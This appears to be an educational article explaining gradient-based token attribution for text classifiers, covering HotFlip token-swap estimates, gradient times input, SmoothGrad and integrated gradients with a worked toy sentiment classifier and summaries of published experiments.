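# Gradient-based token attribution for text classifiers: HotFlip and related methods

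## Text classifiers, tokens and what an attribution score is

Token attribution methods explain individual decisions of text classifiers. A text classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, toxic or not for a comment, or one of several topics for a news story. An attribution method gives each token in the text (a word, a piece of a word or a character) a score meant to reflect how much that token mattered to the label. Software then usually colours the words whose scores pass some threshold.

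*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines the explanation for a text of n tokens as a list of n real numbers, where the i-th number is the estimated importance of token i to the prediction. The numbers can be negative. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a colour convention in which red marks the parts of an input that raise the chosen output and blue marks the parts that lower it. The definition does not specify what "importance" means, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) shows that different methods can highlight surprisingly different words for the same model and text.

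The gradient-based methods came from computer vision. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) mapped the pixels that need to change least to move an image classifier's score most in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to words in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, an early work on visualising language models. Swap-based scores came from research on adversarial attacks, which are small edits that fool a classifier. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used gradients to find the character or word whose replacement should worsen the classifier's prediction most.

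### From text to label

A neural network works on numbers, so text has to become numbers before the network can process it. First, a small program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. In most current language models, the tokens are pieces of words. For example, a tokenizer might leave "eat" whole and split "eating" into "eat" and "ing". Using whole words makes the vocabulary unmanageably large, as *How Different Tokenization Algorithms Impact LLMs and Transformer Models* (2025) explains. Single characters keep the vocabulary tiny, but they carry little meaning and turn even a short text into a long sequence. The usual algorithms for choosing the pieces are Byte-Pair Encoding, WordPiece and Unigram. *A technical curriculum on language-oriented artificial intelligence in translation and specialised communication* (2026) has students compare how all three split the same sentence.

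Attribution scores belong to word pieces, so "eat" and "ing" each get one, and anyone who wants to colour the whole word has to choose how to combine them. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for attribution explanations that reports one score per word by default, because word pieces can be hard to interpret.

Each token has a fixed place in the vocabulary. A one-hot vector represents a token as a list of numbers as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else. In a university lecture, Krishna (2026) uses the examples "motel" and "hotel", whose vectors have their 1 in different positions. If tokens are whole words, each vector may need 500,000 entries or more. One-hot vectors also carry no information about meaning, since "motel" is exactly as far from "hotel" as it is from "conference".

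The network therefore replaces each one-hot vector with an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers learned in training. The embeddings of all tokens form a table with one row per token, and multiplying a one-hot vector by the table gives that token's row. In the image-and-text model of *ReasonCD* (2025), the one-hot vectors have 32,005 entries and the embeddings 4,096, so the table holds about 131 million numbers. In practice a program can look up the row directly, but writing the lookup as a multiplication makes the choice of token part of a differentiable formula.

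The network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, from the embeddings. Another function converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability is one half at z = 0, near 1 for large positive z and near 0 for large negative z, so the label is "positive" whenever z is above zero.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that an attribution method of this kind can explain only one number at a time. The user has to pick this number, the target output, which may be a logit, a probability, a difference between two logits, or the loss, which is the error measure that training reduces. The choice matters, since with several classes the probability of one can rise merely because the logits of the others fell. For that reason, Simonyan and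 colleagues preferred logits when generating images typical of a class. The library of Poché and colleagues also uses logits by default.

### The example classifier

Real classifiers contain far too many numbers to follow by hand. The classifier below is a constructed one. Nobody trained it, and it knows four words, each with an embedding of two numbers:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
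| good | 2 | 0 |
| bad | −2 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 1 |
| film | 0 | 0 |

The first number works as sentiment and the second as negation. Let s be the sum of the first numbers over all words in the text, and n the sum of the second numbers. The logit for "positive" is

z = s(1 − 2n).

For "good film", s = 2 + 0 = 2 and n = 0, so z = 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 and the label is "positive", with a probability of about 0.88. For "not good film", s is still 2 but n = 1, so z = 2 × (1 − 2) = −2. The label is now "negative", and the probability of "positive" drops to about 0.12. This second prediction is the one to explain.

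This crude classifier ignores word order and mishandles double negation ("not not good film" gets z = −6, more negative than with one "not"). But as in real classifiers, the effect of "good" on the output depends on whether "not" is present, which causes much of the trouble with attribution.

### Gradients

A gradient describes how fast an output changes as each input number changes. In "not good film", z starts at −2. Raising the first number in the embedding of "good" from 2 to 2.01 gives s = 2.01 and z = −2.01, so z falls by 0.01 for an increase of 0.01, a rate of −1. If the first number stays at 2 and the second rises from 0 to 0.01, then n = 1.01 and z = 2 × (1 − 2.02) = −2.04, a rate of −4. Each rate is a partial derivative, and the list of them, (−1, −4), is the gradient of z with respect to the embedding of "good".

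The gradient is 1 − 2n for the first number and −2s for the second, so a word's gradient depends on the text it appears in. In "good film", the gradient for "good" is (1, −4), so increasing the first number slightly would raise the logit, whereas after "not" it would lower it.

After a forward pass computes the output, a single backward pass through the network gives the derivatives with respect to every input number, so there is no need to nudge the numbers one at a time. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that this takes one line of code in common software.

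One can also take the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector by treating its zeros and ones as continuous variables. This gradient has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that do not occur in the text. HotFlip uses these entries to estimate the effect of swapping one token for another.

A gradient gives a linear approximation of the classifier's output that is reliable close to the actual input. Removing a word is usually not a small change, so the approximation may become inaccurate long before the word is fully removed.

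### Sensitivity, effect and share

A single score per token can stand for at least three different quantities, and much confusion comes from reading one as another.

Sensitivity is how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the word's embedding. The size of the gradient measures it, and the maps of Simonyan and colleagues show this size. Effect is how much the output would change if the word were removed or replaced. Measuring it requires changing the text and running the classifier again. Bastings and Filippova give the formula as the original output minus the output with that word's embedding set to zero, and they mention a variant that leaves the word out. Both give the same result in the example classifier, since a word with embedding (0, 0) adds nothing to either sum. Share is the part of the output that the word accounts for, where the parts must add up to a total. *The (Un)reliability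 of saliency methods* (2017) reserves the word "attribution" for methods that meet this requirement, known as completeness. For some methods, Ancona and colleagues define the total as the output minus the output for a baseline, a reference input that stands for absent information.

An investment example from Ancona and colleagues shows how sensitivity differs from the other two. A model predicts capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000, which reverses the ranking. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the units also differ, since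 a sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input and a share is in units of output.

In that linear model effect and share coincide, because withdrawing the first investment costs exactly the $105,000 it accounts for. They come apart as soon as words interact. Here is "not good film" again:

- Every token has the same gradient, (−1, −4), because the classifier only uses sums. By sensitivity, "film" matters as much as "good".
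- Deleting "not" moves z from −2 to 2, deleting "good" moves it to 0, and deleting "film" leaves it at −2. The effects (output with the word minus output without it) are therefore −4, −2 and 0.
- Those effects add up to −6, while the whole output is only −2 away from the empty text, where z = 0. They cannot be shares. Any division of the −2 between "not" and "good" needs some further rule for splitting what the two words do only in combination.

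One of the first experiments on real networks also showed the gap between sensitivity and effect. Li and colleagues gave "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" to a simple recurrent network trained on film-review sentences, which correctly classed it as very negative. Yet the gradients were large only for the second clause and almost zero for "I hate the movie". Removing that low-scoring first clause reversed the label, and the network confidently classed "though the plot is interesting" as positive. Li and colleagues had introduced the gradient as a measure of how much each input unit contributes to the decision. They attributed this result to a limitation of first derivatives, which are only a rough approximation in strongly non-linear networks. That seems right, but one should also expect such results when using a sensitivity to measure contribution.

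The right quantity to measure depends on the purpose. Ancona and colleagues argue that sensitivity suits the design of adversarial attacks, which aim to alter the output with the smallest possible change to the input, and that an explanation usually needs the effect of a feature's presence. HotFlip doesn't fit neatly into either category because it uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a replacement.

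The field uses its terms inconsistently. The classic "saliency map" shows sensitivities, but Bastings and Filippova propose reserving "saliency" for a word's marginal effect on the prediction, as distinct from sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues use "local" and "global" attribution for roughly the same distinction. "Attribution score" is the safest general term, as long as one checks which quantity each method computes.

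### Faithfulness and plausibility

A clearly defined attribution score can still lack faithfulness, plausibility or both. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

Highlighted words can look sensible to a person without being faithful to the classifier, and film reviews that contain a numerical rating are an example. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* cites earlier findings on sentiment classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model. After training on reviews from the film site IMDB, these classifiers largely ignored the rest of a review whenever it contained a phrase such as "3 out of 10". In a review that reads "slow, joyless, 3 out of 10", highlights on "slow" and "joyless" would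 look sensible because a person would pick those words, but they would misrepresent a classifier that relied on the rating. Highlights on "3 out of 10" would be faithful and far more useful to a developer, who could see that the classifier had learned a shortcut and might do badly on reviews without ratings.

Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with words that human annotators marked, or by asking people directly, according to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). Neither method tests faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human annotations also reflect what the model should have used, so they are no guide to its reasoning when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg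 worry most about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. Bastings and Filippova also put faithfulness first for developers, since the model a developer is trying to repair need not agree with human intuition.

Whether a score is faithful also depends on how the reader interprets it. In the example classifier, equal scores for "not", "good" and "film" are correct as sensitivities but wrong as an account of which words produced the −2, because "film" adds nothing to either sum and the logit would be the same without it.

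## HotFlip: estimating the effect of swapping one token

HotFlip estimates how much a classifier's output would change if one token replaced another. Ebrahimi and colleagues presented the method as an adversarial attack at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Other researchers have since used it to explain predictions, reasoning that a prediction depends most on the tokens whose replacement would change it most.

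### A swap as a step between one-hot vectors

Suppose position i holds token a. Replacing a with b turns the 1 at a's place in the one-hot vector into a 0, and the 0 at b's place into a 1. The swap is therefore a vector with −1 at a, +1 at b and 0 everywhere else. To first order, the target output J changes by the dot product of its gradient with this vector, and only two entries of the gradient survive:

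estimated change = ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

Here ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) is the derivative of J with respect to token b's entry in the one-hot vector at position i.

The same estimate has a second form. The one-hot vector enters the network only through multiplication by the embedding table, so the derivative for token b equals the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position, gᵢ, dotted with b's embedding. This gives

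estimated change = gᵢ · (e_b − e_a),

the gradient dotted with the new embedding minus the old one. Some of the literature treats the two forms as different techniques. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a method for finding tokens that make language models malfunction, contrasts methods that use one-hot gradients with methods that use embedding gradients. For any given swap the two forms produce the same number, so a difference in accuracy has to come from elsewhere, for instance from trying more candidates.

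In "not good film", the gradient of the logit z is (−1, −4) at every position. Dotting it with the four embeddings gives −2 for "good", 2 for "bad", −4 for "not" and 0 for "film". The estimate for a swap is the new word's value minus the old word's, so replacing "not" with "bad" should change z by 2 − (−4) = 6. With four words in the vocabulary there are only nine possible swaps, and it is easy to run the classifier on all of them:

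| Swap | Estimated change in z | Real change in z |
|---|---|---|
| not → bad | +6 | +2 |
| not → film | +4 | +4 |
| not → good | +2 | +6 |
| good → bad | +4 | +4 |
| good → film | +2 | +2 |
| good → not | −2 | +2 |
| film → bad | +2 | +2 |
| film → good | −2 | −2 |
| film → not | −4 | −4 |

The classifier labels this text "negative", so swaps that raise z work against its decision. If each word's score is the estimate for its best swap, "not" gets 6, "good" gets 4 and "film" gets 2. A search over the actual changes in z gives the same three scores, but the match for "not" is a coincidence. The estimate is highest for replacing "not" with "bad", at 6, but that swap raises z by 2. The actual increase of 6 comes from replacing "not" with "good", which has an estimate of 2.

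### Searching for swaps that change the label

As an attack, HotFlip takes the loss for the correct label as its target output and looks for the swap with the largest estimated increase. One round works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the text and compute the loss (the forward pass).
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the input (the backward pass).
3. At each position, subtract the current token's derivative from every other token's derivative, and rank all the differences together.
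4. Apply the top swap and run the classifier on the new text. If the label has not changed, start again from there.

In each round, HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible swap using one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication of the gradients by the embedding table. Without the gradient, each round would require running the classifier on every possible swap, which is about 900,000 forward passes for a text of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000.

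Always applying the top swap is a greedy search. Ebrahimi and colleagues also used beam search, which keeps the b most promising edited texts at each step instead of one. They scored a sequence of swaps by adding up the estimated effects, recomputing the gradient after each swap. Finding up to r swaps takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. An exact search would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary.

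A wider beam helps in this example. A greedy search on "not good film" applies not → bad, which brings z only to 0, so changing the label takes a second swap. A beam of three also keeps not → film and good → bad, either of which brings z to 2 and changes the label immediately. The beam still leaves out the strongest swap, not → good.

Madsen and colleagues point out that a greedy search, which changes one token at a time, would not find combined effects such as a double negative. In the example classifier, "not bad film" has z = 2. Replacing both "not" and "bad" with "good" raises z to 4, but either replacement alone lowers it, to 0 or to −2. A beam search finds the pair only if it keeps one of these two lower-scoring texts in the beam.

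For character-level classifiers, HotFlip can also insert and delete characters by treating each edit as a series of swaps. Deleting the "o" from "actor" takes two swaps, because the "r" moves one place to the left and padding fills its old position. HotFlip adds up the estimated changes for all N swaps and divides the sum by √(2N), the length of the combined vector. Without this division, an edit early in a word could score highly just because it shifts many characters.

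### The original experiments

The main experiments attacked a character-level classifier trained on AG's News, which has 120,000 training and 7,600 test news items in four classes. The search used a beam of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters. It could only turn a word into a string outside the vocabulary, which made an accidental change of meaning less likely. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" at 57% to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

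When success required a wrong label at confidence 0.5, the search changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character item. When the required confidence was 0.9, it still succeeded on more than 90% of the items. The altered texts reduced human readers' median accuracy only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained the classifier on altered texts as well, a defence called adversarial training. The attack's success rate dropped from 98.16% to 69.32%, and the error on unaltered text fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random character changes lowered the success rate only to 95.63%, and adding noise to the character embeddings lowered it to 87.43%.

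HotFlip also succeeded far more often than an attacker who queried the classifier with random character changes, so the gradient carries information about which characters matter. These success rates don't show how accurate the individual estimates are, because the search runs the classifier on each edited text and can make up for a bad swap with another one.

The results were much weaker for words. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film-review sentences and allowed a swap only if it probably preserved the meaning. The two words had to have the same part of speech, and their embeddings had to have a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) above 0.8. They also excluded swaps that replaced very common function words or only changed a word's inflection. Under these rules, HotFlip found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps,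 or 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

TextAttack, a library of attacks on text classifiers, reproduces this version and allows at most two changed words, based on the "one or two" in the original result.

Some of the 41 are still informative. In a scathing sentence from a film review, replacing "nice" with "wonderful" changed the label. A developer could learn from this that one strongly positive word can outweigh the rest of a very negative sentence.

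### From attack to explanation

An attack has to preserve the meaning of the text, because a review whose "good" has been changed to "bad" should get a different label. An explanation can also use swaps that change the meaning. If replacing "good" with "bad" changes the label and replacing "film" with "movie" does not, the user has learned which of these changes affects the classifier's output, even though the classifier made no mistake.

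*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for explaining language-processing models that explicitly uses HotFlip for this purpose. The toolkit uses it to show how a prediction would change if certain words were replaced, which the paper calls a sensitivity question. Because the aim is to explain the model's own prediction, the toolkit computes the loss for the label the model chose, whether or not that label is correct. In one demonstration, replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" in "I would recommend it to anyone!" changes the label from positive to negative. A targeted version searches for swaps that lead to a specific prediction the user chooses.

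According to its documentation, the toolkit first picks the token with the largest gradient norm and then uses the HotFlip estimate to choose a replacement, whereas the original method ranks all swaps together. The toolkit repeats these steps until the prediction changes. It never replaces the same token twice, and by default it does not replace punctuation or special control tokens.

Choosing the position by gradient norm selects the most sensitive token before considering which replacements exist. The size of a swap's estimated effect can't exceed the gradient norm times the distance between the two embeddings, but a large norm doesn't guarantee that any replacement lies along the gradient. In "not good film", every word has a gradient norm of √17, or about 4.1, so the rule can't choose between them.

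Another option is to use the estimate for each token's best available swap as its attribution score, as in the scores of 6, 4 and 2 above. This score is easy to misread because it depends on which words could replace the token as well as on what the token contributes. For example, "film" gets a 2 even though deleting it would change nothing, because replacing it with "bad" would raise z by 2.

The best-swap score is the largest value of gᵢ · e_b over the vocabulary, minus gᵢ · e_a for the current word. The second term is gradient times input, which the next section covers. In the example, the first term is 2 at every position, so the best-swap scores are 2 − (−4) = 6, 2 − (−2) = 4 and 2 − 0 = 2. In a real network, the gradient differs between positions, and so does the first term, which does not involve the current word.

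Best-swap scores also depend on the list of candidates. Without "bad" in the vocabulary, the scores in the example would fall to 4 for "not", 2 for "good" and −2 for "film". Software often restricts the list. Some models build a token's representation from its characters or its context and have no fixed table of word embeddings to search. For these, Wallace and colleagues construct a substitute table by running a list of words through the part of the model that ignores context. The documented default limits this table to 5,000 words to save memory, so a user may see a weaker swap because the best word was not on the list.

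The number of swaps needed to change the label provides a third kind of evidence. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, counted these swaps using the gradient-norm rule. For a BERT sentiment classifier, a single swap changed the label in 31.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues treat the count as a test of the gradient rather than as a sign that the decision depends on one word, since more swaps are needed when the gradient points to the wrong tokens. They used the count to show the effects of tampering with a model.

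Both readings are possible, and the number of swaps alone isn't enough to tell them apart. In "not good film", the gradient-norm rule needs one swap if it breaks the tie by picking "good" first and at least two if it picks "not" or "film" first, even though the classifier and the text are the same.

### Edited texts as counterfactuals

The edited text can also serve as the explanation, without any scores. A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed input that receives a different label, such as "I hated the movie" for "I liked the movie". In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) tested HotFlip and four other methods of generating them on BERT classifiers. They used 1,000 examples each from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a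 question.

CLOSS, one of the competitors, also searches with gradients, but it takes its candidate words from a language model's predictions of what would fit and measures how the swaps work in combination. Polyjuice uses a version of GPT-2 trained to write counterfactuals. The two variants of FIZLE prompt GPT-4-Turbo. In the table, similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for smaller edits, and perplexity is lower for more natural text. Each cell gives the result for SST-2, then for QNLI.

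| Method | Share of labels changed | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 653 / 132 |
| CLOSS | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 489 / 102 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.69 | 139 / 80 |
| FIZLE-naive | 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 277 / 69 |
| FIZLE-guided | 0.85 / 0.26 | 0.72 / 0.85 | 312 / 80 |

HotFlip made the smallest edits on SST-2 and the least natural ones on both datasets. It failed to change the label for 37% of the SST-2 sentences. Both HotFlip and CLOSS could replace up to 30% of the tokens, and CLOSS changed the label for 96% of the sentences, so most of the sentences where HotFlip failed did have a suitable edit. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a decision is robust. The prompted models did badly on QNLI, but GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old and current models may well do better.

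Unnatural text is also a problem for explanation. "I would recommend it to inadequate!" is unlike real reviews, so a classifier's response to it may reveal little about how it handles ordinary sentences. Madsen and colleagues also note that the user can't control which kind of change the search finds. Replacing "unpredictable" with "unforeseeable" may have the largest effect, when the user would rather know whether changing "women's chess club" to "men's chess club" alters the label.

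### Why the estimate ranks the wrong swap first

The example classifier is simple enough to write the error down exactly. Let Δs be the change in total sentiment that a swap causes and Δn the change in total negation. Starting from "not good film", the real change in z is

−Δs − 4Δn − 2ΔsΔn.

The first two terms are the HotFlip estimate, and the third is the error. The third term is zero unless the swap changes both sentiment and negation, so six of the nine estimates are exact. For not → good, Δs is 2 and Δn is −1, so the third term is +4; the estimate is 2 but the real change is 6. For not → bad, Δs is −2 and the third term is −4. For good → not, the error gives the estimate the wrong sign.

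The gradient describes the classifier with "not" still in the text, where more negative sentiment makes the output more positive. The estimate for not → bad therefore adds a gain of 4 for removing the negation to a gain of 2 for adding a negative word under negation. The two gains can't occur together, because the swap removes the negation that would have made "bad" count as positive.

In general, the error depends on curvature, which is how much the gradient changes between the old embedding and the new one, and on the size of the jump. If "not" could move only halfway towards "good", the estimate would fall from 2 to 1, but the error would fall from 4 to 1. A text can only contain whole tokens, however, so a swap always has to make the full jump to another token's embedding.

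The choice of target output can add curvature. Replacing the logit with the loss for the label "negative" multiplies all nine estimates by about 0.12, so their ranking stays the same. But the estimate for not → good is now 0.24, while the loss actually rises by 3.89. The estimate is too low because the classifier starts out fairly confident, where the loss is nearly flat, and the loss becomes steep only after the label has changed. Using logits avoids this error but doesn't remove the curvature inside the network.

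### How large the error is in practice

Much of the evidence on this kind of error comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal parts of a network produce its behaviour. In activation patching, a standard experiment in that field, researchers run a model on one input, replace the output of one internal component (its activation) with its value from another input, and measure how the model's final output changes. Attribution patching estimates the same change by taking the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two activations, which is the HotFlip formula with activations in place of embeddings.

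In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for the connections inside a small language model. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. For the worst cases, they moved the activation gradually from one value to the other. The effect levelled off along the way, so a straight line drawn from the starting slope overshot. Even so, the estimates were useful for sorting connections, and overall they did better than earlier methods at recovering the ones that previous research had identified as important.

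Gradient-based estimates can also be too small. *AtP* (2024) reports many components with large real effects but small estimates, especially in the attention mechanism, which controls how much each token draws on the others. The function that produces attention weights is almost flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1, so the gradient there is tiny even though a full replacement could redirect the attention entirely. The proposed correction computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the network. Text classifiers built on transformers such as BERT use the same function, so HotFlip may underestimate the effect of swaps for the same reason.

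Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, provide the most systematic measurements. They split the error into a curvature term and a remainder:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. In the example classifier the remainder is zero and the curvature term is exactly −2ΔsΔn. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, the average error on the five components with the largest real effects ranged from about 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. Most of it came from the way the rest of the network responded to the change. Curvature at the altered component itself was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered.

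Such errors can distort a ranking. One component of GPT-2 had the seventh-largest real effect on the task, but its estimated effect was more than four times too small, so it ranked 27th. These errors may be concentrated in a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a test on GPT-2.

The linear estimate can also be quite good. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports that when a single token's activation at one layer of a language model was shrunk by varying amounts, the median effect stayed within about 10% of the linear prediction. Shrinking an activation is a gentler intervention than swapping a token, since it reduces the activation's length but keeps its direction. The test also covered only eight chains of reasoning and excluded places where removing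 the activation had little effect.

There is less evidence on token swaps themselves, and it is less encouraging. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the one-hot estimate while searching for prompts that strongly activate particular features inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. For 50 features, they drew candidate swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which swaps helped. Within that group, higher-ranked swaps were barely more likely to help, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. When they instead drew candidates from the model's predictions of likely text, they found many helpful swaps that the estimate had ranked poorly.

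Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates did help more often. The estimate seems able to separate promising tokens from hopeless ones, but not to order the promising ones reliably. Consistent with this, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that in a HotFlip-style search, the token ranked first by the gradient was the right one to swap only 9% of the time, but the right token was among the top ten 58% of the time.

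Neither study used a text classifier, and a sentiment model might behave more linearly than a feature deep inside a language model. Still, it would be unwise to present the top-ranked swap as the most effective one without testing it.

One of the two main ways to reduce the error is to swap in only tokens close to the original. *GlitchMiner* restricts its search to a small neighbourhood of tokens to keep the linear approximation accurate. This excludes distant words, which may be the more interesting ones for an explanation.

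The other approach is to calculate the curvature. Zhang and Wang do this with one extra backward pass per component, and they divide the curvature term by the estimate to flag results that need correcting. In the example, this ratio is 0.67 for not → bad and 2 for not → good, both above 0.3, the level at which they recommend a check. The correction usually helped in their experiments, but for one model and task it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change was too large for a single curvature term to capture.

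For token swaps, running the classifier on the edited text is simpler than checking curvature. Each candidate swap has its own direction, so a curvature check would need a separate calculation for each one, while a single forward pass gives the exact effect with less computation. It is sensible to use the HotFlip estimates to shortlist replacements at each position, then run the classifier on each resulting text. In "not good film", testing all three replacements for "not" would show that "good" has the largest effect. A shortlist of two would omit "good" because it has the lowest estimate.

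## Scores computed from the gradient at the input and along a path

A HotFlip score depends on which replacement words are available. Several other methods use the same gradient but don't need a list of replacements. Some use the gradient at the original text, and others average it over many altered versions of the text's embeddings.

### Gradient norm and gradient times input

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the target output with respect to eᵢ, the embedding of token i. The gradient norm is the length of this vector:

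‖gᵢ‖ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + …)

The norm of gᵢ equals the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a small distance in any direction. In "not good film", gᵢ is (−1, −4) at every position, so all three tokens score about 4.12. The norm also can't show whether a word raised or lowered the output, because it is never negative.

Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

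scoreᵢ = gᵢ · eᵢ

In a linear model such as the investment example, this product is exactly what a feature adds to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product a reasonable starting point for deep networks because the gradient plays the role of the coefficients. The example gives:

- "not": (−1 × 0) + (−4 × 1) = −4
- "good": (−1 × 2) + (−4 × 0) = −2
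- "film": 0

These numbers follow from HotFlip. If the replacement is the zero vector, the HotFlip estimate gᵢ · (e_b − e_a) becomes −gᵢ · e_a, which is gradient times input with its sign reversed. The sign is reversed because HotFlip estimates the effect of removing the word, while gradient times input estimates the effect of its presence. The embedding of "film" is the zero vector, so the earlier HotFlip estimates of +4 for not → film and +2 for good → film are examples of this calculation.

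Both of those estimates were exact, so gradient times input also matches the measured effects of deletion in this example. Like the other HotFlip estimates, it is inaccurate when one word changes both sentiment and negation. Suppose the vocabulary had a fifth word, "joyless", with embedding (2, 1), which combines positive sentiment with a negation. "Joyless film" has z = −2, and deleting "joyless" brings z to 0, so the word's real effect is −2. Gradient times input gives −2 − 4 = −6.

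### Averaging over noise

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that the gradients of an image classifier can fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical to a person and get the same label. If so, the gradient at one exact point may say little about the classifier's behaviour nearby. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input n times and average the gradients:

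SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ g(x + noise), with noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

For images, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, inspecting 200 images and finding the averaged maps more coherent. They acknowledge that a noisy map could also accurately show what the network does.

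The text version by Wallace and colleagues adds a little noise to every embedding, averages the gradients and then takes the norm. Averaging first lets fluctuations in opposite directions cancel.

SmoothGrad does not change the gradient for "not good film". The gradient is (1 − 2n, −2s), which varies linearly with the embeddings, so averaging it over zero-mean noise still gives (−1, −4). SmoothGrad can help only where the gradient is irregular at small scales, and its scores still measure sensitivity.

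### Saturation and integrated gradients

A more serious problem arises when the output has stopped responding to a feature that produced it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this, known as saturation, with the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are both 0, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. SmoothGrad doesn't help unless the noise is large enough to reach back below x = 1. Something similar could happen in a review with five words of strong praise, if an internal unit of the classifier reaches its maximum after two of them.

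Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients on the way from a baseline to the actual input. With x for the embeddings of the text and x′ for those of the baseline, the score for token i is

IGᵢ = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a program approximates the integral with m steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a zero vector for every token.
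2. Create m inputs in which every embedding has moved 1/m, 2/m and so on up to the whole way from the baseline to its real value.
3. Run a forward and a backward pass on each input and average the gradients.
4. Multiply the average gradient by the difference between embedding and baseline, entry by entry, and add up the products for each token.

As the input to f goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

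At fraction α of the path from a zero baseline to "not good film", sentiment is s = 2α and negation is n = α. The gradient with respect to (s, n) is (1 − 2α, −4α), which averages to (0, −2) over the path. "Not" therefore scores 1 × (−2) = −2, "good" scores 2 × 0 = 0, and "film" scores 0.

"Good" has a score of 0 because its contributions cancel. In the first half of the path, less than half of "not" is present, so more positive sentiment still raises the logit and "good" contributes +0.5. In the second half, the negation is strong enough to reverse the effect, and "good" contributes −0.5. The classifier still depends on "good", since deleting it would change z from −2 to 0, but someone who saw only "not" highlighted could conclude that the classifier ignored it.

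| Method | not | good | film | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 12.37 |
| SmoothGrad, with norm | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 12.37 |
| Gradient times input | −4 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
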